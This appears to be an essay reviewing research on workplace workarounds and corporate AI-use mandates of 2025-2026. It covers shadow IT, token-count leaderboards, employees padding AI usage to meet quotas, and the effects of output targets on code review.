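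Navision is designed for staff to take goods off the shelf as soon as a customer buys them for delivery. In Hong Kong, one crowded warehouse serves four shops and outside contractors make the deliveries, so goods stay on the shelf until the night before the van leaves. The shop's records therefore showed an item as sold while the warehouse's records still showed it in stock. Staff also had to enter goods one at a time, so a shipment of 1,000 items meant 1,000 entries. When a typhoon cancelled deliveries, they had to rebook every customer individually. One coordinator, who handled 600 to 700 orders a day, said that rebooking had taken two or three hours on the old system and would take more than three days on the new one.

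The staff therefore exported the data to Excel, planned the deliveries there and shared the files by email and on common drives. "Basically 100% of my work requires workarounds," one supervisor said. The staff did this openly and carried on when a boss told them to stop. But as with Ruth's chatbot, the practice was visible to some people and hidden from others, because managers elsewhere in the company could see only what was in Navision.

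This case is more direct evidence than the hospital studies on whether mandates cause unsanctioned use. The shops, contractors and typhoons stayed the same, but when headquarters changed the software, the work moved into spreadsheets. Staff remembered the old system, which had been approved, as a good fit, and they would presumably have kept it if given the choice. However, the evidence comes from one site, the interviewees belonged to a branch that had lost an argument with headquarters, and the researchers could not interview anyone at headquarters. The case also can't separate the effect of compulsion from the effect of a bad fit, because the new system was both compulsory and poorly suited to the warehouse. Staff might not have turned to spreadsheets if the compulsory system had suited it.

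*Switching to Using Shadow IT in Mandatory Technology Context* describes people who covertly replace an official system with their own spreadsheets or cloud file-sharing services, and keep switching to such tools despite their employers' efforts to stop them. It treats shadow IT as a move from one product to another, much like Ruth's choice between the firm's assistant and her own chatbot.

### When workarounds help

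Davison and colleagues, who include Steven Alter, the proposer of the theory of workarounds, argue that the warehouse did better by breaking the rules than it would have by following them. On this reading, a firm can also learn from workarounds what its official system lacks. The staff still used Navision for recording sales and ordering stock, where it worked, and used Excel where it didn't. If headquarters had looked at the spreadsheets, it would have learned fairly exactly which features were missing.

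Wei, Chen and Rice (2023), in *We can work it out*, looked for a measurable benefit from workarounds at a large state-owned Chinese bank that had introduced a single credit management system in all its branches at the same time. About a year later, they asked loan officers how much their branch worked around the system, and matched the answers of 264 officers in 68 branches with the bank's lending records. Officers sometimes sent out bills from Excel when the system froze. In some branches they shared accounts so that colleagues could serve customers whose usual officer was off duty.

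Branches that used more workarounds lent more in the following year. The paper estimates a gain of 13.8% for each standard deviation of workaround use, which is roughly how far a typical branch is from the average. That percentage depends on how the model scaled lending, so the direction is more reliable than the size. The paper predicted that workarounds would harm lending over three years, but it found no significant effect on average.

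The average combined two different patterns, depending on how often a branch's system failed. Where it often failed, branches with more workarounds lent more in the first year and over three years, though the three-year gain was only marginally significant. Where it rarely failed, branches with more workarounds lent no more in the first year and less over three years. This fits the idea that workarounds are useful when they get round a real obstacle and wasteful when there is none. With only 68 branches, a few unusual ones could shift the pattern.

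Lending is also an incomplete measure of a bank's success. The system's functions included assessing risk and deciding how much credit to offer. A branch that bypasses those steps might lend more money to people who won't repay it, which would look like good performance in the records the researchers used. Account sharing has a similar drawback, because the customer is served but the decision is recorded under the name of an employee who wasn't working.

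In a second study, Wei and colleagues surveyed 275 salespeople in 68 units of an electronics company over six months. In units where workarounds were common, individuals used more of them three months later. Salespeople who used more workarounds got slightly better ratings from their managers, about 0.06 of a point higher for each extra point of workaround use, with both measured on seven-point scales. The ratings averaged 6.4 out of 7, which left little room for higher scores.

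### Inside the system or outside it

A broad measure of workarounds can combine behaviours with opposite effects. *Conform or Workaround?* separates workarounds inside the official system from those outside it. The study followed 228 accountants in 57 groups at a Chinese electricity company that was introducing new accounting software. Some worked around the software from inside, by storing payment terms in data fields meant for something else, while others kept paper files and spreadsheets outside it. The researchers first asked about group norms, then three months later about use of the software. After another three months, they asked group leaders to rate the accountants' work.

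Accountants who followed the prescribed methods more closely or made more use of workarounds inside the system got better ratings, while those who made more use of workarounds outside it got worse ones. The coefficients were 0.06, 0.07 and minus 0.07 respectively, about as small as the effect on the salespeople. The company's annual appraisals gave broadly the same results, as did a survey of 220 employees at a multinational in China. One possible reason for the worse ratings is that work outside the system is harder to combine with colleagues' work. Leaders may also not see all of it, or may mark people down for going their own way.

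The study also measured how strictly each group enforced its norms. Accountants in strict groups followed the prescribed methods more and used fewer workarounds of both kinds. These effects were much larger than those on performance. In an online experiment, 240 Americans imagined working in either a strict or a relaxed group and said how they would use a new system. Those in the strict group rated their likely use of outside tools 4.88 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.35 in the relaxed group. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to how the group was described, but participants were predicting their behaviour in a job they didn't have.

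The electricity company strongly encouraged use of the software but did not require it, because managers worried that the new system might fail. The accountants had workarounds anyway, which shows that people can go outside an official system even when it isn't compulsory.

The accountants' spreadsheets seem to have hurt their ratings, while the warehouse's spreadsheets kept its deliveries going. The difference may be that Navision could not practically handle the warehouse's deliveries, whereas the accounting software could do much of the accountants' job, if awkwardly. It may also have helped that the warehouse staff all used the same files, so nobody had to reconcile private versions. The bank's results support the first explanation, since workarounds there helped where the system kept failing.

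Workarounds seem to do most harm where the official step protects someone other than the person skipping it. A nurse who scans a barcode on the doorframe instead of the patient's wristband saves a walk, but puts the patient at risk. The same step can also be an obstacle. When a patient has no wristband to scan, the nurse can hardly withhold the medicine until someone prints a new one.

### Four predictions for AI

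None of these studies concerns AI, but they suggest that unsanctioned AI use should follow poor fit and heavy workload more closely than attitudes. At Ruth's firm, the people who paste documents into their own chatbots should mostly be those with long tenders and close deadlines, whatever they think of AI. An output target adds to workload, so it should lead more people to use unapproved tools than a quota of prompts does. The evidence that workload and fit matter is fairly good. That they matter more than attitude is partly a guess, because the Dutch researchers didn't measure attitudes and the warehouse staff had come to dislike a system that didn't work for them. A chatbot is also much easier to bring to work than a scanner, so enthusiasts have more scope to use their own tools than the nurses did. The prediction would be wrong if enthusiasm for AI predicted outside use among people with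 the same workload and approved tools, and did so more strongly than workload or tools did.

The firmest support is for the prediction that company records will show compliance while practice differs. The evidence includes the copied wristbands, the morphine that nobody gave, the shared bank accounts and a warehouse whose spreadsheets headquarters couldn't see. Ruth's forty trivial prompts, like the barcode on the doorframe, create a record of compliance. Padding may be easier to spot than a false scan if the AI log keeps the text of each prompt. But the log misses her chatbot at home, so a firm that sees use of its assistant rise after a mandate won't know whether outside use rose or fell.

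Errors should be more common where someone bypasses a check. For Ruth, the check is reading the summary against the tender. Even the approved assistant's summary may do a lot of harm to the proposal if she skips this check, and an unapproved chatbot's may do little if she doesn't. Researchers who want to explain errors should therefore record whether anyone checked the work as well as which tool produced it. They should also record how busy people were. Otherwise, like the Dutch team, they won't be able to tell whether errors came from skipped checks or heavy workloads.

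Some unsanctioned use should help the firm, mostly where the approved tool cannot do the task. If the approved assistant can't handle an eighty-page document, Ruth's chatbot may well produce a better proposal and win the order. The warehouse comparison is limited, though, because its staff kept their spreadsheets on company drives. Ruth sends a hospital's tender to an outside provider, so her firm can lose control of the document even if it wins the order.

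## Company AI mandates in 2025 and 2026 and how employees responded

Large companies began ordering office staff to use AI in 2025. Most of the public evidence about how the staff responded comes from leaked memos, company statements and employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. This evidence covers more firms than the studies of barcodes and warehouses, but no researcher observed these employees directly.

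Shopify, which makes software for online shops, issued one of the best-known early mandates. Its chief executive, Toby Lütke, told employees in a 2025 memo that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation" (Osmonbekov, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, 2026). *Adopt or Else* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter essay that collects such policies from news reports, adds that teams had to show that AI couldn't do a job before they could ask for a new employee. A whole team might therefore have to do without a colleague if it neglected AI. Staff objected, and Shopify quietly adjusted the rule. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, instead punished individuals by dismissing engineers who didn't take up its tools.

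Coinbase may not be unusual. In a 2025 survey of 1,295 American business leaders by AIResumeBuilder.com, a CV-writing site, 58% said their companies required staff to use AI, according to Jordamøn. A tenth of those, or about 6% of the total, said they fired employees who refused. The figures are only a rough guide because they rely on managers' descriptions of their own firms.

### From expectation to performance review

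During 2026, several large firms began to count AI use in decisions about pay and promotion. Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation the following year, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that by February 2026, managers were judging how well employees used the company's in-house AI tools, and the result affected bonuses and promotions. Dashboards tracked adoption by team, and an internal game called Level Up awarded badges for milestones. Some employees called this micromanagement and worried that it would penalise specialists whose work AI could do little to help.

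Other firms counted different things. The table draws on Jordamøn, Rumage's *Your AI Use Is a Performance Metric Now* (2026) and, for Salesforce, Agarwal and colleagues.

| Company | Requirement | What it measured | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Regular use of key AI tools by senior staff | Weekly logins | A weaker case for promotion |
| Amazon | Weekly use of in-house AI coding tools | Share of use against an 80% target | No reported penalty |
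| Block | Daily use of generative AI by everyone | Use, as part of performance evaluations | A worse evaluation |
| Google | AI use as a factor in the 2026 reviews | Managers' assessment | A worse review |
| KPMG | AI use as a graded item in the 2026 reviews | A grade | A worse review |
| Microsoft | Evidence of how staff apply AI | Employees' own figures | A worse review |
| Salesforce | Minimum monthly spending on tokens | The token bill | No reported penalty |

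The practice spread quickly. In early February, eWeek wrote that Google had not yet formally tied AI use to reviews, but by late March Rumage listed Google among the firms that had.

Some of these measures are easy to satisfy. An Accenture manager could do so by logging in every Monday and doing nothing else with the tool. Salesforce's minimum penalises efficiency, because an engineer who does the same work with half the tokens moves further from the target.

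Unhappiness at these firms is hard to attribute to the AI rules. At Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, one employee told leaders at a staff meeting that morale was the worst in four years. But Block was also dismissing people at the time and had cut roughly a tenth of its 11,000 staff since the start of February.

### Tokenmaxxing

By the spring of 2026, people in the industry were calling the practice of using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing". Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, defines it as driving up one's own AI consumption to look good in internal statistics, whether or not this helps the work. Others use the word for any heavy use that a company encourages. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive".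 If that is right, the engineer's heavy use was productive, but a token count would look the same for someone gaming the metric by running an agent on a pointless task.

The best-documented leaderboard was Claudeonomics, which a Meta employee built independently and named after Anthropic's Claude models. It tracked more than 85,000 colleagues, displayed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Munis reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the average of roughly 700 million per employee. At $5 per million tokens, the top user's tokens would have cost more than $1.4 million.

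Some Meta employees left agents working for hours to push up their totals, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much of the 60 trillion was padding. Agarwal and colleagues found at JetBrains that agents resend most of their context with every request, so a long, genuine session can also produce a very large count. Two days after the news site The Information reported on the leaderboard, its creator took it down, explaining that someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta said it had not asked for the removal.

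In the spring, Amazon began to deploy MeshClaw, an in-house tool that lets employees create agents that connect to workplace software and carry out tasks for them. In May, the Financial Times reported that staff were using it to automate unnecessary work so that managers would see them using more AI. Ars Technica carried the story as *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Employees also competed on an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank.

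This is good evidence that padding happened and that pressure to use AI was a reason for it, but very poor evidence of how much there was. Some of the employees were describing what colleagues did, and people who are annoyed with their employer are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. If a reporter found five engineers who knew of padding at a company with 20,000, the story would read the same whether 50 engineers were doing it or 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues call the reports of inflated usage "anecdotal" for much the same reason. Amazon closed Kirorank in May over the needless computing costs, but a few people can run up a high bill, since the Meta leaderboard showed that a single person can use hundreds of times the average.

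Amazon had told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews, according to *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026). Several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching the numbers anyway, and one spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools. They acted on that belief rather than on the stated policy. A researcher who sorted companies by written policy would put Amazon among the firms that do not judge people by token counts, and might then conclude that padding has little to do with mandates.

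### Kiro and Claude Code

Amazon was also deciding which coding tool its engineers should use, the closest AI counterpart to the Hong Kong warehouse, where headquarters imposed software that the staff had argued against. In October 2025, after a roughly six-month assessment, Amazon changed its guidance on OpenAI's Codex to "Do Not Use", and it briefly gave Anthropic's Claude Code the same label, according to a Reuters story that Slashdot quoted. The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reports that in November two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, told staff that Kiro, Amazon's own code-generation tool, was now the recommended one. Amazon would keep supporting the tools already in use but did not plan to add more from outside.

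By February 2026, Amazon engineers needed formal approval to use Claude Code for production work, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026). About 1,500 employees endorsed its formal adoption in a thread on an internal forum, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, which summarises a Business Insider report. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, whose models Kiro runs on, and Amazon's cloud business sold Claude Code to customers. One employee wrote that customers would wonder why they should trust a tool that Amazon "did not approve for internal use". An Amazon spokesperson quoted by dev.ua replied that the company had not banned Claude Code, but had stricter requirements for tools that write production code and a procedure for granting exceptions.

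Some complaints were about Kiro itself. A New York developer, called Dina in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026), said the tool often produced flawed code that she then had to correct or throw away. She described "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused". She and many of her colleagues did not think it made them much faster.

These accounts describe open complaints, and none includes an engineer who used Claude Code on production code without approval. The dispute doesn't show whether a mandate caused unsanctioned use, because someone who had broken the rule would be unlikely to say so on a company forum. There is also reason to expect less unsanctioned use at Amazon than at Ruth's firm. Kiro and Claude Code run on models from the same company, so the time an engineer could save by switching may have been small compared with the risk of putting Amazon's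 source code through an unapproved tool. The engineers who wanted Claude Code clearly preferred it, but perhaps not enough to take that risk.

Unlike the warehouse staff, the engineers also had a way to get what they wanted. In May 2026, Amazon made both Claude Code and Codex available to them. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that, according to a spokesperson, 83% of engineers were using Kiro. In February the company had put the figure at roughly 70%. Neither figure measures the use of other tools. An engineer who opened Kiro once for a small task could count as a user while doing everything else by hand or with another tool, and the 80% target gave engineers a reason to do this.

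Meta has promoted its own tools more gently. In June 2026 it said it would steer staff from outside coding tools, particularly Claude, towards its in-house assistant MetaCode, while keeping outside models available, as 张 reported in *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Later in the year Meta encouraged employees to try Hatch, an in-house agent, without requiring it. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* reports that some were wary because they had learned in April that Meta planned to train AI on their keystrokes. Meta later paused that programme. Their wariness was unrelated to how well Hatch worked, so improving the tool would not have removed it.

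### Budgets replace leaderboards

Many companies that had pushed staff to use more AI in early 2026 were limiting it by the summer, mostly because of the cost. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Agarwal and colleagues. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Uber, Meta and AT&T were all capping employees' use by June. Meta announced its limits only weeks after pushing staff to adopt AI tools, The Information (2026) reported. The company expected its internal use to cost billions of dollars that year. It planned to introduce token budgets in 2027 and was building a central dashboard to track spending and flag unusual consumption.

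Accenture made the same change. In February it was counting senior employees' logins, but by August it had asked staff to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails and presentations, according to SHRM, the American professional body for human resources.

A cap could push people towards unsanctioned tools more strongly than a usage quota does. In the earlier invented example, Ruth had 40 tasks a month, and the approved assistant saved her 5 minutes on each while her own chatbot saved 15. Suppose her firm now limits the assistant to 20 of those tasks. It would then save her 100 minutes a month, while using the chatbot for everything would save her 600. If the risk of discovery has an expected cost of £100, the extra 500 minutes are worth having if she values a saved minute at more than 20 pence, down from 25 pence before the cap. The effect would be stronger still if her director cut the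 budget but kept the output target. This prediction is based on made-up figures, and the reports on Meta, Uber and AT&T do not describe anyone turning to a personal account after reaching a limit.

Other reversals had more to do with what the measures rewarded. Duolingo, the language-learning company, made AI use a separate item in performance reviews in 2025. Employees complained that this encouraged AI use unconnected to any business result, and SHRM reported in August 2026 that the company had dropped the item. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said that where AI couldn't help someone do the job well, "we're not going to force you". At Shopify, Lütke did not withdraw the baseline expectation, but in September he complained of "slop grenades", his term for AI-generated emails and code that colleagues have to spend time reviewing.

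Meta changed its performance reviews at the start of September. Two executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, told engineers that the company "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". They added that AI agents now assisted with 93% of code changes and that adoption was not a goal in itself, according to a Wallstreetcn article by 龙, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. Meta may have dropped the measure both because people gamed it and because it had worked, since a mandate to adopt AI has little left to achieve at that level of use.

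Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company had always judged people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance reviews. Some employees dispute this, Cornelißen reports, and the Wallstreetcn article lists token use among hundreds of metrics in Meta's performance management system. About two dozen employees sued in July over Meta's May layoffs, alleging that the usage figures counted against staff who could not use the tools while away because of illness or a new child. Meta rejects the claim. This account of the lawsuit comes from *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026), in the small e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, which also reports that employees' token consumption was still rising as they tested Hatch.

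Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers on 27 October. Terk Terkowitz, a vice president and senior engineer, wrote that token counts and lines of code were "deeply flawed" measures of productivity, and that making them targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complicated. He wrote that engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools should document why and explain this to their managers, and he called such a result "a finding, not a failing". This gives engineers an approved way to report the kind of mismatch between tools and work that the Hong Kong warehouse staff dealt with in Excel.

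Amazon kept measuring AI use, however. Terkowitz wrote that adoption metrics still "correlate well with the outputs that matter". He encouraged managers to compare the heaviest and lightest AI users on their teams, and to find out why the lightest use it so little and whether the heaviest are producing correspondingly more. An engineer who uses AI little may run a few needless agent tasks to avoid that conversation.

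## Usage logs from firms that set AI targets

Reporters found employees at Amazon and Meta who padded their AI use, but could not establish how common this was. Measuring this requires the text of the prompts, which companies rarely show to outsiders. Gong and colleagues obtained the prompts from the Chinese medical-device company that ordered about 5,000 staff to send an internal assistant 200 queries a month.

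The order covered everyone outside production, including sales, research and technical support. The company had built the assistant on language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and adapted it to its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Staff could use it from 1 March 2025, but by the end of that month only 14.8% had sent it a query. On 31 March the chief executive's office made its use compulsory. The fine for repeatedly missing the target was 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

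### How staff reached 200

In April, 31.2% of staff used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did in May. By the end of June, 59.1% had tried it. About four in ten had still not sent a query after three months under a rule with fines, and it is unclear what their branches did about them.

Those who did use the assistant often stopped once they reached the target. Of all monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200. That share would have been under 0.5% if totals had been spread evenly between 1 and 220. Only 5% of totals were above 220. Staff also left many queries until the end of the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% to 8% for each of the last few days.

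The researchers had a language model sort every query by how closely it related to the employee's job. Three people also sorted a random 1,000 queries, and their majority view mostly matched the model's. The researchers counted a query as low quality if it was off-task or exactly repeated one the same person had already sent that month. Under the 200 target, 31% of queries were low quality. Off-task examples included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about cooking fish in an air fryer.

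The 31% is only a rough measure of padding. It may include people who repeated a question to get a better answer, or who really wanted to know about the fish. But it misses repeats with even one word changed, and queries that are about work but serve no purpose. One of the paper's examples asks whether the basic requirements for medical devices are safety and effectiveness, which anyone at a company that makes them presumably knows. Padding of this kind would count as work, so the true share may well be higher than 31%.

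### What a lower target removed

After three months, branches told headquarters that employees found 200 queries a month too time-consuming. Headquarters halved the target without looking at the logs, and its memo left some branches unsure whether the change was binding. Nineteen branches switched to 100 in July, and eight more switched between August and December. Fifteen were still enforcing the 200-query target at the end of the year.

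The researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each employee's use when their branch switched with the change over the same months in branches that had not switched.

The branches that switched had used the assistant more from the start, averaging 88 queries per employee a month against 67 in the others. But the method allows for a constant gap, and use in the two groups had moved in parallel before the switch. Employees also seem to have known which target applied to them, because the cluster of totals near 200 moved to around 100 in each branch when it switched.

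| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer | 42.9 fewer to 16.9 fewer |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer | 33.1 fewer to 19.0 fewer |
| Other, work-related queries | 2.7 fewer | 14.2 fewer to 7.5 more |
| Sales, for sales staff only | 7% higher | 1% to 15% higher |

Queries of all kinds fell by about 30% of the average. The average is much smaller than 100 because it includes people who sent few queries or none. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall.

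The 90% figure makes the estimate for work-related queries look more certain than it is, because the estimate's interval includes a loss of 14 a month. When the researchers let each branch follow its own trend, the estimated loss was 8.7, and low-quality queries made up 73% of the fall instead of 90%.

The average also combines two groups whose work-related queries moved in opposite directions. Employees who had come close to 200 in at least one month cut about 59 queries, of which about 39 were low quality and 20 work-related. The rest sent as many queries as before, but about 13 fewer were low quality and 14 more were work-related. The 20 work-related queries that the first group dropped could equally have been useful questions prompted only by the higher target or padding that looked like work. The logs don't record whether anyone used the answers, so there is no way to tell from them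 which it was.

The estimated 7% rise in sales is the hardest result to explain. It comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and leaving out any one branch gives a similar figure. But those salespeople sent only about 30 fewer queries a month. At a minute each, that saves half an hour, which could hardly raise sales by 7%. The paper also finds that sales were lower by about 0.025% for each additional low-quality query a salesperson sent in a month. On that basis, 28 fewer would go with a rise of about 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate. Gong and colleagues suggest that the end-of-month rush to fill the quota may also have taken time from selling, which could matter if many sales close in the same few days, but they could not test this. The result is good evidence that halving the quota did not reduce sales, but weaker evidence that it raised them by as much as 7%.

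The causal estimates cover only the cut in the quota from 200 to 100. They do not show what would have happened without a quota, or which number would be best. The evidence on the original order is only descriptive. The share of staff who had tried the assistant rose from 14.8% to 46% in the month after the order, so sudden a rise that the order must explain most of it, though a month-old tool would probably have gained some users anyway.

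### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025, one software company set an output target, telling its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. He et al. analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs from Cursor and Claude Code, two commercial coding tools that the company paid for.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. After adjusting for developers' use of AI, the researchers found that output rose by only about 10% after the company announced the target.

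To estimate what AI contributed, the researchers applied the same method to each developer's first use of either tool, comparing that developer with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and the gain grew with practice to about 46% by April 2026. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output over nine months, while the lightest users gained nothing. Some of that difference may exist because productive developers have more work to give the tools and so use them more. The researchers' preferred method puts the average gain over the whole period at 22%. Two stricter methods put it at 14% and 18%, and the 18% was not statistically significant.

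The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when output rose for both AI users and non-users. Better models, automated reviewers and pressure from the approaching deadline could all have contributed. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI in total multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09. They credit the target with prompting many developers to use AI for the first time, but they don't estimate how many would have started anyway.

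The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller changes. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Size is weaker evidence than it used to be, though, because AI tools can write long-winded code. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures what the extra code was worth. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

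### Who read the code

As output doubled and the company took on more developers, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review on average.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
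| An automated review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes skip careful review, some of them with automatic approval.

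Reviewers still scrutinised AI-written code. After the announcement, a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than another of the same size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Human checking was spread more thinly because there was so much more code to check. The multitasking argument predicts this when a firm measures merged changes but not how carefully people read them.

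The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and after AI-labelled changes, authors were no more likely to turn to bug fixes than to new features. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But people undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and fewer people were reading the code. Faults that make the product harder to maintain may not show up for years.

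All this happened with approved tools, so the oversight gap arose without unsanctioned ones. The record of who checked a change may name the person who pressed a button, but it doesn't show whether that person spent an hour on the code or four seconds. The automated reviewer may have caught more bugs than a tired colleague would have, but the person responsible for the product ends up knowing less about what is in it.

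The same could happen to Ruth, the invented proposal writer, if her director demanded twice as many proposals, because her manager would have twice as many to sign. If she used only the firm's assistant, the text of the tenders would stay under the firm's control, but her manager would have no more time to read her proposals.

### Heavy use without a target

Comparing how much AI people use with how much they produce doesn't work as a way to find padding, because token use varies widely at similar levels of output even without a target. Agarwal and colleagues studied 404 engineers at JetBrains, which set no target for AI use, over five weeks in the summer of 2026. They matched the tokens the engineers used with coding agents to their commits, which are saved sets of changes to code, and sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Token use at the 90th percentile was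 39 to 240 times that at the 10th, depending on the group.

Differences between engineers explained 79% of the variation in weekly token use. The number and size of commits and similar measures of work explained 38% of the differences in token use between engineers, but only 13% of the week-to-week differences for the same engineer. In weeks when engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made about 10% more commits. If the extra tokens caused the extra commits, which the study can't establish, a quota that doubled everyone's token use would raise the number of commits by about 10%.

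Much of the remaining use was for work that never becomes a commit. Up to about two fifths of the tokens did not vary with the week's commits. In a company survey, 89% of technical employees' evaluations of the two main agents mentioned using them for something besides writing code, such as data analysis, research or planning. Some of the use was wasted. When asked what had made them lose time, 49% of those who gave a substantive answer described wrong or poor output.

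An engineer who uses 200 times as many tokens as a colleague may be researching a difficult problem or struggling with a confused agent rather than padding their usage. Press reports of enormous totals therefore can't be used to estimate padding. Gong and colleagues could estimate it because they had the text and timing of every query.

Staff also take up AI without a quota. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, by Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), who all work at Microsoft, covers tens of thousands of the company's engineers in the first four months of 2026. Microsoft offered them Claude Code and Copilot CLI, a coding agent from its subsidiary GitHub, and the paper describes no minimum level of use. Engineers whose direct manager had recently used Copilot CLI had 82% higher odds of trying it in a given week, which would raise a 10% chance to about 17%. When more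 than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager were using it, the odds were 216% higher, which would raise a 10% chance to about 26%.

Engineers may have copied their colleagues, or people who like new tools may work in the same teams. The researchers also suggest that a manager's use may act as an implicit or explicit instruction. If so, individual teams can have something like a mandate even when the firm has no written one.

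Microsoft engineers who took up the tools merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). They did so without a quota or an announced goal of doubling, so some of the growth at the company He and colleagues studied would probably have come without its target.

### No time to learn

If gains from AI depend on practice, a target can hinder them. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, call this the "productivity pressure paradox". Managers expect faster work because their staff now have AI, and deadlines tighten. Developers then have no time to learn which tasks the tool suits or how to instruct it, so they return to the methods they know, and the pressure continues without the expected gains. One developer said the team had little time to learn because "we are already overburdened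 with the tasks that we need to do".

The researchers interviewed 54 developers, in 27 pairs, at a large multinational software company. Each pair worked on the same team, in similar jobs and with the same programming language, but one member used GitHub Copilot, the company's approved assistant, far more than the other. Over eight weeks in spring 2025, the frequent users had used it on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on a median of 5.5.

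Pressure can't fully explain these differences, because both members of a pair shared a manager. One developer set aside a whole day to try the tool, while a teammate kept to uses that other people had already tested. The evidence for the paradox also relies on what developers said about their deadlines and doesn't include any measurement of them.

Evidence from the company with the doubling target supports half of the argument. Output there grew with practice, and a developer who barely used the tools gained nothing from them, but the target did not prevent these gains. The company's engineers had a year to meet the target and as many tokens as they wanted. Engineers may respond differently to a manager who expects results by the end of the month.

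The paradox suggests another way an output target could lead to unsanctioned use. In the earlier example, Ruth would use the outside chatbot only if it saved her more time than the approved assistant. Under a tight deadline, she might use it just because she already knows how. Learning the assistant might take her a week, and the tender is due on Thursday. This is a conjecture, since the developers whom Miller and colleagues quote describe going back to familiar methods, not to another AI tool. If it is right, firms that raise output targets should see less unsanctioned use when they give staff time to learn the approved tool, even if the tool stays the same.

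### The tools that company logs leave out

Researchers cannot test that prediction with company logs, because the logs record only tools that the company runs or pays for, and often not all of those. The studies miss different kinds of AI use, and these gaps would distort their results in different ways.

| Study | AI use in the records | What use of other tools would do to the results |
|---|---|---|
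| Gong and colleagues | Every query to the internal assistant | Hide any move to or from outside chatbots |
| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, plus a label on AI-written pull requests | Put AI users among the non-users, so that the gain from AI looks smaller |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Coding agents that run through the company's gateway | Make some engineers seem to produce a lot with few tokens |
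| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot, including Copilot in code editors | Put AI users among the non-users, as at the company with the doubling target |
| Miller and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, for staff who had not opted out of data collection | Class a heavy user of another tool as an infrequent user |

Only Miller and colleagues discuss unapproved tools directly. They warn that developers who used "non-compliant tools" such as Cursor could appear in their data as infrequent users despite relying heavily on AI. They do not say how many developers did this.

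Absence from the logs is not evidence of unsanctioned use either. Of the 584 JetBrains engineers in the original sample, 178 had no recorded use of coding agents, but only 3% of respondents to the company's survey had used no AI tool that the company paid for. The survey also covered other kinds of staff, but the gap suggests that most of the 178 were using approved chatbots or assistants that the gateway does not track. The survey asked which company-paid tools people used, so employees who relied on personal accounts could not report that.

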